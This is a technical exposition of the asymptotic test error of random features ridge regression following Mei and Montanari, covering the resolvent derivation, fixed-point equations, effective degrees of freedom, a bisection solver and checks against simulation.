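Gaussian equivalence explains why the test error depends on so few properties of the network, but it does not give the error's value. To calculate it, Mei and Montanari write the error as a combination of three traces and build one large symmetric matrix that contains everything in those traces. They then find the traces of this matrix's resolvent by removing one hidden unit or one sample at a time. This gives two complex equations, which reduce to one real equation in one unknown.

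### The ridge solution and its error

Let X be the n × d matrix with rows x_i and Θ the N × d matrix with rows θ_j. The features of all training samples form the n × N matrix

Z = σ(XΘᵀ/√d)/√d,

where σ acts on each entry separately. The network's outputs on the training set are √d·Za, so the training objective is quadratic in the output weights a. Setting its gradient to zero gives

â = GZᵀy/√d, with G = (ZᵀZ + ψ1ψ2λI)⁻¹.

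G is the resolvent of ZᵀZ at −ψ1ψ2λ and has the same role as the resolvent of XᵀX/d in linear regression. The factor ψ1ψ2 = nN/d² comes from the normalisation of the penalty. No eigenvalue of G can exceed 1/(ψ1ψ2λ), for any draw of the samples and weights. The proof uses bounds of this kind at almost every step, and they diverge as λ → 0, so the theorem keeps λ fixed and positive while d grows.

To get the test error, we need the covariance of each feature with the target and the average product of each pair of features, both taken over a fresh input x.

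v_j = E_x[f_d(x)σ(⟨θ_j, x⟩/√d)]

U_jl = E_x[σ(⟨θ_j, x⟩/√d)σ(⟨θ_l, x⟩/√d)]

Expanding the square in the definition of R gives

R = E_x[f_d(x)²] − 2⟨v, â⟩ + âᵀUâ.

This formula is exact for a network of any size. The simplification comes from U, which in the limit consists of a constant μ0² in every entry plus

μ1²ΘΘᵀ/d + μ*²I.

The constant lets the network fit the mean of the target. Mei and Montanari show that the error in this mean vanishes and that the constant does not otherwise affect the limit. From here on, U denotes the sum without the constant.

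### Three traces

R still depends on the vector β in the target. The inputs and the first-layer weights have no preferred direction, however, so every β of length F1 gives the same distribution of errors, and we can average over all of them. The average of ββᵀ is F1²/d times the identity matrix, and this turns each quadratic form in β into a trace. Let Z1 = μ1XΘᵀ/d be the linear part of the feature matrix. After averaging over the noise as well, Mei and Montanari obtain

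R ≈ F1²(1 − 2Ψ1 + Ψ2) + (F*² + τ²)Ψ3 + F*²,

with

Ψ1 = (1/d)Tr[Z1ᵀZG],

Ψ2 = (1/d)Tr[GUG·Zᵀ(XXᵀ/d)Z],

Ψ3 = (1/d)Tr[GUG·ZᵀZ].

They also show that the variance of R over β and the noise vanishes, so the average describes a typical network. For a linear target, the overlaps are M = F1²Ψ1 and Q = F1²Ψ2 + τ²Ψ3. In the main theorem, the function B is the limit of 1 − 2Ψ1 + Ψ2, and V is the limit of Ψ3.

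Ψ2 and Ψ3 differ only in the matrix between Zᵀ and Z. In Ψ2 this matrix is XXᵀ/d, because the linear part of the target is correlated across samples. The product of ⟨β, x_i⟩ and ⟨β, x_l⟩, averaged over β, is F1²⟨x_i, x_l⟩/d. In Ψ3 it is the identity matrix, because the noise values are independent.

For each degree from two upwards, the matrix of correlations between samples of the target's nonlinear part converges in norm to the identity, as the corresponding matrix for hidden units does. On the training set, this part of the target therefore has the same covariance as independent noise. The features are almost uncorrelated with it, so it adds nothing to the term in Ψ1, and the final F*² term remains.

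### Why the singular values of Z are not enough

The singular values of Z determine every trace built from ZᵀZ and G alone. Jeffrey Pennington and Pratik Worah found the limiting distribution of these singular values in 2017. But Ψ1, Ψ2 and Ψ3 also contain Z1, U and XXᵀ/d, whose eigenvectors or singular vectors differ from those of Z. Two networks with the same singular values of Z can therefore have different test errors, depending on how well the large singular directions of Z line up with the linear part of the features.

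The noise term, Ψ3, is the easiest to calculate. As λ → 0, it becomes (1/d)Tr[(ZᵀZ)⁺U], where ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) calculates this term with the resolvent of a simpler block matrix.

Hastie and colleagues use a regression model in which the labels are a linear function of the features, whereas in the random features model the target is a function of the original input. They found that, in their model, a purely nonlinear activation, such as |u| after suitable shifting and scaling, gives the same limiting error as independent Gaussian features. Gaussian equivalence explains this result, because when μ0 = μ1 = 0 the replacement feature u_j is μ*w_j and no longer depends on the shared input. The main theorem for random features excludes this case. When μ1 is not zero, the full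 error also requires Ψ1 and Ψ2, which Mei and Montanari point out are not contained in the resolvent used for the noise term.

### The block matrix

Mei and Montanari put the hidden units and the samples into one symmetric matrix with N + n rows:

A(q) =
[ s1·I + s2·ΘΘᵀ/d  Zᵀ + p·Z1ᵀ ]
[ Z + p·Z1  t1·I + t2·XXᵀ/d ]

The first N rows belong to the hidden units and the last n rows to the samples. The five numbers q = (s1, s2, t1, t2, p) are all zero in the network we want to study. To see why the matrix is useful, start with q = 0. A then has zeros in both diagonal blocks, and A² has ZᵀZ and ZZᵀ there. From the identity (A − ξI)⁻¹ = (A + ξI)(A² − ξ²I)⁻¹, the choice

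ξ = i√(ψ1ψ2λ)

gives a resolvent whose unit block is ξG, whose sample block is ξ(ZZᵀ + ψ1ψ2λI)⁻¹, and whose lower-left block is ZG. The ridge penalty thus becomes an imaginary number at which we evaluate the resolvent of A.

The other matrices that appear in the traces enter A through the five parameters. If A changes by a small amount εD, its resolvent changes by −ε(A − ξI)⁻¹D(A − ξI)⁻¹ to first order. The derivative therefore has D between two copies of the resolvent, just as Ψ2 and Ψ3 have U between two copies of G.

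| Parameter | Matrix it adds | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| s1 | I, in the unit block | the μ*² part of U, in Ψ2 and Ψ3 |
| s2 | ΘΘᵀ/d, in the unit block | the μ1² part of U, in Ψ2 and Ψ3 |
| t1 | I, in the sample block | the covariance of the noise, in Ψ3 |
| t2 | XXᵀ/d, in the sample block | the covariance of the linear signal, in Ψ2 |
| p | Z1 and its transpose, off the diagonal | the product of Z1 with ZG, in Ψ1 |

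Differentiating the log-determinant of A − ξI with respect to these parameters and then setting q = 0 gives all three traces. The simpler matrix for the noise term corresponds to p = t1 = t2 = 0 in the limit ξ → 0.

The block matrix A also has a practical advantage over ZᵀZ. Each entry of Z appears separately in A, whereas each entry of ZᵀZ is a sum over all samples. Removing a hidden unit or a sample therefore removes one row and one column of A.

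### Removing one hidden unit

Let m1 be the sum of the first N diagonal entries of (A − ξI)⁻¹, divided by d, and let m2 be the sum of the last n diagonal entries, also divided by d. For Gaussian inputs and weights, each differs from its mean by more than δ with probability at most 2exp(−c₀dδ²), for some constant c₀ > 0. Since all hidden units have the same distribution, m1 is close to ψ1 times the expected value of the Nth diagonal entry.

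The Schur complement formula expresses this entry through the matrix that remains after we delete unit N. At q = 0, the deleted column is zero in the rows of the other units. In the sample rows it is the vector z with z_i = σ(⟨θ_N, x_i⟩/√d)/√d. The entry is therefore

1/(−ξ − zᵀR′z),

where R′ is the sample block of the resolvent of the remaining matrix A′.

In linear regression, the quadratic form was close to a trace because the sample we left out was independent of all the others. That argument doesn't apply here, because z and A′ are both functions of the inputs x_1, …, x_n, and deleting unit N removes only θ_N, not the inputs. If z were independent of A′ and σ had mean zero, the same argument would give zᵀR′z ≈ (μ1² + μ*²)m2.

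The solution is to split every vector into a part along θ_N and a part perpendicular to it. With e = θ_N/‖θ_N‖, write

x_i = α_i e + x̃_i and θ_j = η_j e + θ̃_j.

For Gaussian vectors, α_i and η_j are independent standard normal variables, and they are independent of all the perpendicular parts. This is not quite true on the sphere, because the fixed length of a vector links its two parts. Mei and Montanari therefore do the calculation for Gaussian vectors and prove separately that the change of distribution does not affect the limiting traces.

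Since ‖θ_N‖ is close to √d, we have z_i ≈ σ(α_i)/√d, so z depends only on the numbers α_i. An entry of A′ that connects sample i with unit j is

σ((⟨x̃_i, θ̃_j⟩ + α_iη_j)/√d)/√d.

The second term in the argument is of order 1/√d, so we can expand σ around the first. The correction is σ′(⟨x̃_i, θ̃_j⟩/√d)α_iη_j/d, and we can replace σ′ by its average, which equals μ1 by integration by parts. For polynomial activations, the matrix of all remaining errors has norm of order 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors. Hence

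A′ ≈ Ã + Δ,

where Ã contains only perpendicular parts, and Δ has μ1αηᵀ/d and its transpose in the off-diagonal blocks and zeros elsewhere.

We cannot drop Δ, even though its entries are of order 1/d, much smaller than those of Ã, which are of order 1/√d. Δ has rank two, and its norm is of order one because ‖α‖‖η‖/d is close to √(ψ1ψ2). It also acts along α, which is correlated with z because both come from the inputs' components along θ_N.

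Now z, α and η are independent of Ã, so we can calculate all the necessary quadratic forms. Let R̃ be the resolvent of Ã, using whichever block fits the vectors on either side. In the limit,

- zᵀR̃z → (μ1² + μ*²)m2;
- zᵀR̃α/√d → μ1m2, since E[ασ(α)] = μ1 for a standard normal α;
- αᵀR̃α/d → m2 and ηᵀR̃η/d → m1;
- zᵀR̃η/√d → 0 and αᵀR̃η/d → 0, since η is independent of z and α.

These limits use the traces for A in place of those for Ã. This is valid because deleting one row and column changes the sum of the diagonal entries by at most 3/Im ξ, which becomes negligible after division by d. The effect of losing one dimension is also negligible.

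To put Δ back, use the Sherman–Morrison–Woodbury formula, which extends the Sherman–Morrison formula to changes of higher rank. The result is

zᵀR′z → (μ1² + μ*²)m2 + μ1⁴m1m2²/(1 − μ1²m1m2) = μ*²m2 + μ1²m2/(1 − μ1²m1m2).

The nonlinear part of the feature contributes μ*²m2, as if its entries were independent. The linear part would contribute μ1²m2 if its entries were independent, and the denominator corrects for their dependence. When 1/(1 − μ1²m1m2) is expanded in powers of μ1²m1m2, each factor of μ1²m1m2 comes from passing once more from the samples to the other units and back through their shared components along θ_N.

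### The two equations

Substituting this result into the Schur complement formula gives the first equation. The second comes from removing a sample and splitting all vectors along x_n:

m1 = ψ1/(−ξ − μ*²m2 − μ1²m2/(1 − μ1²m1m2)),

m2 = ψ2/(−ξ − μ*²m1 − μ1²m1/(1 − μ1²m1m2)).

Exchanging units with samples exchanges the equations. If μ1 = 0 they reduce to the Marčenko–Pastur equations for a matrix with independent entries.

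The argument for q ≠ 0 is the same, except that Δ also has the blocks s2ηηᵀ/d and t2ααᵀ/d. The parameter p only replaces μ1 by μ1(1 + p), because Z + pZ1 is the feature matrix of the activation σ(u) + pμ1u. With

D = (1 + s2m1)(1 + t2m2) − μ1²(1 + p)²m1m2,

the general equations are

m1 = ψ1/(−ξ + s1 − μ*²m2 + [s2(1 + t2m2) − μ1²(1 + p)²m2]/D),

m2 = ψ2/(−ξ + t1 − μ*²m1 + [t2(1 + s2m1) − μ1²(1 + p)²m1]/D).

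Mei and Montanari need this form for the three traces, because they differentiate with respect to q before setting q to zero.

Such equations can have several solutions, but only one gives the traces. Mei and Montanari identify it by first taking ξ with a large imaginary part. The right-hand sides then map a pair of small discs around zero into itself and at least halve the distance between any two points, so by Banach's fixed-point theorem the discs contain exactly one solution. Analytic continuation extends this solution to every ξ in the upper half-plane, including the value that corresponds to the ridge penalty.

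### One real equation

At that value of ξ and q = 0, the unit block of the resolvent is ξG. Its trace is a positive multiple of i, and the same holds for the sample block. We can therefore write

μ*m1 = ia and μ*m2 = ib

with positive numbers a and b. (Mei and Montanari call the left-hand sides ν1 and ν2.) Set x = ab, which from here on is a number and not an input, and let

g = ζ²x/(1 + ζ²x) and h = x + g.

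Then μ1²m1m2 = −ζ²x. Inserting this into the first equation and dividing by i leaves

a(√(ψ1ψ2λ̄) + b + ζ²b/(1 + ζ²x)) = ψ1.

The last two terms in the bracket, multiplied by a, are x and g. This gives the first of the following equations, and the second follows in the same way:

√(ψ1ψ2λ̄)·a = ψ1 − h,

√(ψ1ψ2λ̄)·b = ψ2 − h.

Multiplying them eliminates a and b:

(ψ1 − h)(ψ2 − h) = ψ1ψ2λ̄x.

Since h is an explicit function of x, this is one real equation in one unknown. It follows by algebra alone from the definition in Mei and Montanari, who state their final formulas in terms of χ = ν1ν2 = −x.

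Because a, b and x are positive, the solution must satisfy 0 < h < min(ψ1, ψ2). As h increases across this interval, the left-hand side falls from ψ1ψ2 to zero while the right-hand side rises from zero, so there is exactly one solution. This solution grows as x grows from zero. The equation has another root with h > max(ψ1, ψ2), but a and b would be negative there, so a numerical solver should search only below min(ψ1, ψ2).

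### Effective degrees of freedom

The number h has a direct statistical meaning. The fitted values on the training set are ZGZᵀy, and the trace of ZGZᵀ adds up how strongly each fitted value responds to its own label. In regression without a penalty, this trace equals the number of independent parameters. With a penalty it is the effective number, usually called the effective degrees of freedom. If s_k are the singular values of Z, it equals

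Σ_k s_k²/(s_k² + ψ1ψ2λ),

so each singular direction counts as a fraction of one parameter.

The trace follows from the equation for a. We have Tr[ZGZᵀ] = N − ψ1ψ2λTr G, and (1/d)Tr G = m1/ξ. Therefore

(1/d)Tr[ZGZᵀ] = ψ1 − √(ψ1ψ2λ̄)·a = h.

The fit has h·d effective degrees of freedom. The bound h < min(ψ1, ψ2) holds because Z has at most min(N, n) nonzero singular values, and each contributes less than one degree of freedom.

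The two parts of h also have separate meanings. The block inverse formula says that column N of ZG equals minus the (N, N) entry of the resolvent times R′z. Multiply this column by the nonlinear part of z. That part is uncorrelated with α, so Δ drops out and the quadratic form is just μ*²m2. Summing over all N units and dividing by d gives −μ*²m1m2, which is x. Up to the negligible contribution of the mean,

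x = (1/d)Tr[(Z − Z1)ᵀZG] and g = (1/d)Tr[Z1ᵀZG] = Ψ1.

So the nonlinear parts of the features have x·d degrees of freedom and the linear parts have g·d. Since g is always below 1, the linear parts have fewer than d degrees of freedom, where d is the number of coefficients in a linear function of the input. The overlap of the network with the target is M = F1²g.

For ReLU units with d = 100, N = 200 and n = 300, h approaches 2 as the penalty goes to zero, so the fit uses all 200 degrees of freedom. In this limit x ≈ 1.228 and g ≈ 0.772, so about 123 degrees of freedom go to the nonlinear parts and 77 to the linear parts. With λ̄ = 1, or λ ≈ 0.091, x ≈ 0.385 and g ≈ 0.515, which leaves 90 degrees of freedom, 39 nonlinear and 51 linear. The penalty removes about two thirds of the nonlinear degrees of freedom, which do not help the prediction, but only one third of the linear ones.

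The denominator in g corrects for the dependence between the entries of Z. Without it, g would be ζ²x, and this example would give 109 degrees of freedom at λ̄ = 1 instead of 90.

### Linear pencils

Free probability, the theory of large random matrices as variables that do not commute, offers another way to reach such equations. Adlam and Pennington (2020), in *The Neural Tangent Kernel in High Dimensions*, used it for the linearised two-layer network with both groups of features, those from a_j and those from θ_j. They start with Gaussian equivalence, which for σ with mean zero replaces the feature matrix by

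Z = μ1XΘᵀ/d + μ*W/√d,

where W has independent standard normal entries. The test error then becomes a sum of traces of products and inverses of independent Gaussian matrices.

A linear pencil is a larger block matrix that contains such an expression in its inverse, although each of its own blocks is at most linear in the random matrices. One way to build it is to name the intermediate results. Suppose we want to solve (ZZᵀ + cI)v₁ = y, with c = ψ1ψ2λ. Define

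v₂ = Xᵀv₁/√d,

v₃ = μ1Θv₂/√d + μ*Wᵀv₁/√d,

v₄ = Θᵀv₃/√d.

Then v₃ = Zᵀv₁, and the original equation becomes

cv₁ + μ1Xv₄/√d + μ*Wv₃/√d = y.

None of the four equations contains a product of random matrices. Together they form a linear system with a 4 × 4 block matrix, and the first block of its inverse is (ZZᵀ + cI)⁻¹. For such block matrices, operator-valued free probability gives a fixed-point equation for a small matrix whose entries are the normalised traces of the inverse's blocks, so no new leave-one-out argument is needed. Adlam and Pennington construct a block matrix of this kind, called a linear pencil, for each term in the test error, including the terms with two inverses, and reduce the result to two polynomial equations for two traces.

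The method is convenient when the expression inside the inverse becomes more complicated. Adlam and Pennington show that in the proportional regime the features from θ_j add only a multiple of XXᵀ/d and a multiple of the identity to the kernel matrix. In the pencil, this changes the constant c and adds one term in Xv₂ to the last equation, but the matrix still has 4 × 4 blocks. With leave-one-out, we would have to rederive how the removed column depends on the rest.

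Their result also gives h another use. If the network's output is zero before training and the test labels carry the same noise as the training labels, the limiting test error is

(training error)/(1 − h/ψ2)²,

where the training error is the mean squared residual without the penalty. This is the classical generalised cross-validation formula, written here for the case in which only the output weights are trained. In the ReLU example, the test error is about twice the training error at λ̄ = 1, and the ratio rises to nine as the penalty vanishes.

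Adlam and Pennington report that their formula for the random features model without a penalty agrees with that of Mei and Montanari, though the derivations differ. Linear pencils require Gaussian matrices, so a proof must first justify replacing the nonlinear features with Gaussian ones in every trace in the error. Mei and Montanari note that A(q) is related to a linear pencil, but its blocks contain the original nonlinear features, which the leave-one-out argument handles directly. Pencils are therefore easier to use when an equivalence theorem already covers the model and only algebra remains, particularly for kernels with several terms.

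## Solving the equations and checking the answer against simulation

The derivation leaves one real equation in one unknown, x, which a short program can solve. The program takes as input the ratios ψ1 and ψ2, the penalty λ, the activation function and the variances F1², F*² and τ². A simulation with a hundred input dimensions is large enough to test the result, and a second check requires only the training data.

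### The procedure

1. Compute μ0, μ1 and μ*² from the activation function. Set ζ² = μ1²/μ*² and λ̄ = λ/μ*².
2. Find x by bisection, as in the code below.
3. Set g = ζ²x/(1 + ζ²x) and h = x + g.
4. Compute D = ψ1ψ2 − h² − g²(ψ1 + ψ2 − 2h), and from it
   B = ψ2(1 − g)[ψ1(1 − g) + xg]/D and V = [h² + g²(ψ1 − 2h)]/D.
5. The test error is R = F1²B + (F*² + τ²)V + F*². Add τ² to get the error on noisy labels.

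```
lo = 0
hi = min(psi1, psi2)
repeat 50 times:
    x = (lo + hi)/2
    h = x + zeta2*x/(1 + zeta2*x)
    r = (psi1 + psi2 - sqrt((psi1 - psi2)^2 + 4*psi1*psi2*lambdabar*x))/2
    if h > r: hi = x
    else:     lo = x
```

The constants in step 1 are integrals over a standard normal variable. They can be computed numerically if they have no closed form, but when the activation is nearly linear, μ*² is a difference between similar numbers and loses significant digits. Gerace and colleagues give values for checking the computation. For the sign function, μ1² = 2/π and μ*² = 1 − 2/π, so ζ² ≈ 1.75. For the error function erf, μ1 = 2/√(3π) and μ* ≈ 0.200, so ζ² ≈ 10.6.

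The code in step 2 treats (ψ1 − h)(ψ2 − h) = ψ1ψ2λ̄x as a quadratic in h, with x held fixed. The minus sign before the square root gives the solution r below min(ψ1, ψ2). As x increases, h rises and r falls, so they cross exactly once between 0 and min(ψ1, ψ2). They also cross exactly once when λ = 0, where r equals min(ψ1, ψ2).

Mei and Montanari obtain B and V from the limit of the log-determinant of A(q) − ξI, divided by d. They express this limit as a function of m1, m2 and q that is stationary in m1 and m2 at the fixed point. Its first derivatives with respect to q therefore need only the explicit dependence on q, while the second derivatives also involve the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives in m1 and m2. The resulting B and V are ratios of fifth-degree polynomials in χ = −x. Dividing the numerators and the denominator by −(1 + ζ²x)³ gives the shorter formulas in step 4.

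A second derivation confirms these formulas. *Dimension-free deterministic equivalents and scaling laws for random feature regression* (Defilippis, Loureiro and Misiakiewicz, 2024) approximates the test error for a much wider class of features, using one real equation for an unknown ν2. For the network studied here, substituting ν2 = μ*²/(dx) turns that equation into the one in step 2, and the paper's bias and variance become F1²B and τ²V.

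### Why bisection is safer than iteration

Alternatively, one can iterate the two complex equations for m1 and m2. At the ridge value of ξ, this means updating the positive numbers a and b, whose product is x. The iteration converges quickly if N is far from n or the penalty is sizeable. If N is close to n and the penalty is small, it can appear to have converged when it has not.

For ReLU units with n = 3d, N = 1.01n and λ = 10⁻⁸, a/b is about 420 at the solution. If a and b both start at 1 and the iteration updates them simultaneously, each pass multiplies a/b by at most N/n = 1.01, so reaching the solution takes more than 600 passes. After about 25 passes, the product x is still wrong but changes by only about 10⁻⁶ per pass. A program that stops there returns V ≈ 1,030 instead of the correct value of about 100. It also gives h ≈ 3.013, which violates the bound h < min(ψ1, ψ2) = 3, so checking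 this bound catches the error.

Defilippis and colleagues also iterate, but each pass evaluates a square root like the one in the code. This works well at N = n, where the error shrinks about fourfold per pass for ReLU with n = 3d and a negligible penalty. The scheme slows down for very wide networks, and at N = 100n each pass removes less than 1% of the remaining error. Fifty bisection steps narrow the initial interval by a factor of about 10¹⁵, regardless of the width and the penalty.

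Bisection can still go wrong if one applies it to the product form. The function

F(x) = (ψ1 − h)(ψ2 − h) − ψ1ψ2λ̄x

is positive at x = 0, but near N = n it can also be positive at x = min(ψ1, ψ2), because both brackets are negative there. The interval then contains two roots, and the sign test cannot locate either. Newton's method and general polynomial solvers can land on the second root, where h > max(ψ1, ψ2).

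This wrong root is easy to recognise because it gives a negative B, which is impossible for a squared error. At any root, D equals −x times the derivative of F. F is decreasing at the correct root and increasing at the wrong one, so D is positive at the correct root and negative at the wrong one. The numerator of B is always positive, so B has the same sign as D. For example, for ReLU with N = n = 3d and λ = 0.001, the wrong root is x ≈ 2.632, with B ≈ −0.38 and V ≈ −3.64.

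### ReLU networks with three samples per dimension

The table gives the solution for ReLU units (ζ² = 2.7519) with ψ2 = 3. A penalty of 0 means the limit of the formulas as λ → 0.

| N/d | λ | x | g | h | B | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.810 | 0.690 | 1.5 | 0.620 | 1.000 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 1.755 | 0.828 | 2.583 | 0.577 | 2.95 |
| 3.3 | 0 | 2.145 | 0.855 | 3 | 1.476 | 10.32 |
| 6 | 0 | 2.145 | 0.855 | 3 | 0.173 | 1.322 |
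| 12 | 0 | 2.145 | 0.855 | 3 | 0.076 | 0.656 |
| → ∞ | 0 | 2.145 | 0.855 | 3 | 0.028 | 0.322 |

Without a penalty, h equals min(ψ1, ψ2), so x and g are the same in every row with N > n. No bisection is needed in these rows. Writing m for min(ψ1, ψ2), x is the positive root of

ζ²x² + (1 + ζ² − ζ²m)x − m = 0.

For N = 6d this becomes 2.7519x² − 4.5039x − 3 = 0, and the rest of the row follows:

x = (4.5039 + √(20.285 + 33.023))/5.5039 = 2.1449

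g = 3 − 2.1449 = 0.8551

D = 18 − 9 − 0.7312 × (9 − 6) = 6.806

B = 3 × 0.1449 × (6 × 0.1449 + 2.1449 × 0.8551)/6.806 = 0.1726

V = (9 + 0.7312 × 0)/6.806 = 1.322

If the target is linear with F1² = 1 and the label noise has variance τ² = 0.5, the test error R is 0.173 + 0.5 × 1.322 = 0.834, and the error on noisy labels is 0.834 + 0.5 = 1.334. If the labels are noiseless but the target also has a nonlinear part of variance F*² = 0.5, R is 1.334, because R includes F*².

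Two special cases are useful for testing a program. Without a penalty and with N < n, the formulas reduce to V = ψ1/(ψ2 − ψ1) and B = ψ2(1 − g)/(ψ2 − ψ1), so the first row must give V = 1 exactly. For N/d → ∞ they become

B = ψ2(1 − g)²/(ψ2 − g²) and V = g²/(ψ2 − g²),

with or without a penalty, provided that g comes from the matching equation ψ2 − h = ψ2λ̄x.

### The simulation

Mei and Montanari ran simulations that are easy to repeat, with d = 100, n = 300, 20 runs at each width, and penalties of 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻³. They used the smaller penalty in place of zero for numerical stability.

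First, draw Gaussian vectors for the inputs x_i and the first-layer weights θ_j, and rescale each one to length √d. Choose β with length 1 and set y_i = ⟨β, x_i⟩ + ε_i. Let Φ be the n × N matrix with entries σ(⟨θ_j, x_i⟩/√d), without the extra factor 1/√d that Z contains. The output weights solve

(ΦᵀΦ + (nNλ/d)I)a = Φᵀy.

If N > n, it is cheaper to solve the equivalent system with n unknowns and set a = Φᵀ(ΦΦᵀ + (nNλ/d)I)⁻¹y.

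Averaging (⟨β, x⟩ − f(x))² over fresh inputs then estimates the generalisation error. The individual errors are roughly Gaussian, so 10,000 inputs determine this average to about 1.4%. Every run needs new inputs, noise and first-layer weights. Reusing the weights would leave out part of the variation between networks.

The arithmetic should be 64-bit. ReLU features have a positive mean, which gives ΦᵀΦ one eigenvalue of about μ0²nN, or 14,000 at N = n = 300. The penalty term at λ = 10⁻⁸ is 9 × 10⁻⁶, more than a billion times smaller than that eigenvalue, and 32-bit numbers have only about seven significant digits.

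Defilippis and colleagues prove, under assumptions on the features and the penalty, that the relative difference between the predicted generalisation error and that of a single network is typically of order n^(−1/2) + N^(−1/2), up to logarithmic factors. In their simulations with a penalty of 0.1, it shrinks like one over the square root of the smaller of N and n. For n = 300, 1/√n is about 6%, so single runs should scatter by several per cent and averages over 20 runs by perhaps one or two. A gap of 20% well away from N = n points to a mistake. Doubling d, N and n together will shrink a finite-size effect but not a gap caused by an error in a formula or a penalty.

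When N = n and λ = 10⁻⁸, the formulas give B ≈ 149 and V ≈ 1,029, but at d = 100 these values are a poor guide to a typical run. The penalty adds 9 × 10⁻⁸ to each eigenvalue of ZᵀZ, and the smallest eigenvalue is typically of order 10⁻⁶ at this size. In most runs, therefore, the penalty has little effect, and the error depends on how small that eigenvalue is. A single run can dominate an average over 20. At λ = 10⁻³ the penalty adds 9 × 10⁻³, far more than the smallest eigenvalue, and the comparison is reliable even at the interpolation threshold.

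### A check from the training data alone

The generalised cross-validation formula from the previous section needs neither fresh inputs nor the values of F1², F*² and τ². For a network of finite size, with H = ZGZᵀ, it estimates the error on noisy labels by

(1/n)‖y − Hy‖²/(1 − Tr H/n)².

In the proportional limit the denominator becomes (1 − h/ψ2)². For the random features model, the formula also follows from the limits that Mei and Montanari derive for the training objective and for the squared length of a. In the notation used here, the minimum of the training objective converges to

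(1 − h/ψ2)[F1²(1 − g) + F*² + τ²].

Subtracting the limit of the penalty term leaves the mean squared residual, and dividing this by (1 − h/ψ2)² gives R + τ².

For example, in the row with N = 3d and λ = 0.001, with F1² = 1, F*² = 0 and τ² = 0.5, the training objective is 0.0933, made up of 0.0440 from the penalty and 0.0493 from the residuals. Since 1 − h/ψ2 = 0.139, whose square is 0.0193, the estimate is 0.0493/0.0193 = 2.554. The formulas for B and V give R = 2.054, and adding the noise variance τ² also gives 2.554. Dividing the whole objective by 0.0193 would instead give 4.83. This mistake is easy to make because the training error that Mei and Montanari plot includes the penalty.

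For N > n and λ → 0, the residuals and 1 − Tr H/n both go to zero. Both contain the factor c = ψ1ψ2λ, and cancelling it gives a form that remains usable:

(1/n)‖(ZZᵀ + cI)⁻¹y‖²/[(1/n)Tr(ZZᵀ + cI)⁻¹]².

Comparing the cross-validation error, the error on fresh data with noisy labels and the theoretical error helps to locate a fault. If the first two agree but the theoretical error differs, the fault is probably in the constants, the penalty or the assumed variances. If the first two differ, the features may not behave like Gaussian ones.

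The inputs of varying length from the discussion of Gaussian equivalence show this second pattern. In linear regression with three samples per dimension and no penalty, the expected mean squared residual is 2τ²/3 whatever the lengths of the inputs, so generalised cross-validation gives 1.5τ². This is correct for Gaussian inputs, but the true error on noisy labels is 1.673τ² in the example with κ² equal to 0.2 or 1.8. Ordinary leave-one-out cross-validation divides each residual by its own 1 − H_ii before squaring and averaging, and gives the right answer in this example too.

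### Common mistakes

The most common mistake involves the ridge penalty, which papers normalise differently. The table shows what to substitute for Mei and Montanari's λ to get the same fitted function. f is the network's output, σ_j is the output of hidden unit j, and the last column uses d = 100, N = n = 300 and λ = 0.001.

| Source | Objective | Equivalent penalty λ′ | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
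| Mei and Montanari | (1/n)Σ(y − f)² + (Nλ/d)Σa_j², with f = Σa_jσ_j | λ | 0.001 |
| Defilippis and colleagues | Σ(y − f)² + λ′Σa_j², with f = Σa_jσ_j/√N | (n/d)λ | 0.003 |
| Gerace and colleagues, fixed-point equations | ½Σ(y − f)² + ½λ′Σa_j², with f = Σa_jσ_j/√N | (n/d)λ | 0.003 |
| Gerace and colleagues, objective as printed | ½Σ(y − f)² + ½λ′Σa_j², with f = Σa_jσ_j | (nN/d)λ | 0.9 |

The table has two rows for Gerace and colleagues because their main text defines the prediction without the factor 1/√N, while their overlap equations assume it. The last row also applies to software that minimises Σ(y − f)² + λ′Σa_j² with unscaled features. A wrong factor matters most near the interpolation threshold. For example, entering 0.003 for λ at N = n = 3d lowers V from 2.95 to 1.60. The closed-form ridge solution printed in Defilippis and colleagues' paper is missing the inverse on the matrix ZᵀZ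 + λI.

Another error comes from the misprinted definition of ζ mentioned earlier, in Theorems 1 and 7 of the arXiv version of Mei and Montanari's paper. The equations contain ζ², which for ReLU should be 2.752 but becomes 7.573 with the misprint. At N = 6d without a penalty, V changes only from 1.322 to 1.417, but B drops from 0.173 to 0.065. This error could easily go unnoticed in a comparison on very noisy data, so at least one test should use noiseless labels.

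The order of the limits also matters. A simulation with the pseudoinverse sets λ = 0 at finite d, a case the theorem does not cover. At N = n, the formula diverges as λ → 0, although each simulated network has a finite error. It is safer to use the same small positive λ in the formula and the simulation, then reduce it tenfold in both. Away from N = n, neither result should change noticeably.

Finally, label noise may be included in one error and not the other. Mei and Montanari, like Defilippis and colleagues, compare the network with the noiseless target, while Gerace and colleagues compare it with a fresh noisy label. Training and cross-validation errors are always computed with noisy labels. When Mei and Montanari plot training and test error together for τ² = 0.5, they add 0.5 to the test error. If two curves differ by τ² at every width, label noise is almost certainly the reason.

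## What the solution says about width, noise and regularisation

Without a ridge penalty, the formulas for B and V split into the error of a very wide network and a term that depends on the width. The second term explains why extra units help beyond N = n and why the error peaks even when the labels contain no noise.

### Adding units beyond N = n

When λ → 0 and N > n, h equals ψ2, and x and g do not depend on the width. Substituting h = ψ2 into B and V and collecting terms gives

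B = ψ2(1 − g)²/(ψ2 − g²) + (1 − g)·n/(N − n),

V = g²/(ψ2 − g²) + n/(N − n).

The first term in each line is the limit for N/d → ∞. If R∞ is the test error in that limit, then

R = R∞ + S·n/(N − n), where S = F1²(1 − g) + F*² + τ².

The width appears only in n/(N − n), which falls from infinity at N = n towards zero as N grows. We can see directly from this that B and V both decrease strictly with N above N = n, as Mei and Montanari prove. For ReLU units with n = 3d, F1² = 1 and τ² = 0.5, R∞ is 0.189 and S is 0.645, so the error falls from 0.834 at N = 2n, as calculated earlier, to 0.404 at N = 4n.

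S collects everything that the linear parts of the features leave unexplained: the label noise, the nonlinear part of the target and a share 1 − g of its linear part. The network still has to fit all of this on the training set, and it uses the nonlinear parts of its features to do so. On a fresh input, those parts only add variance, in the amount μ*²Σ_j a_j². Mei and Montanari's formula for the squared length of the output weights reduces here to

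μ*²Σ_j a_j² = xS/(ψ1 − ψ2).

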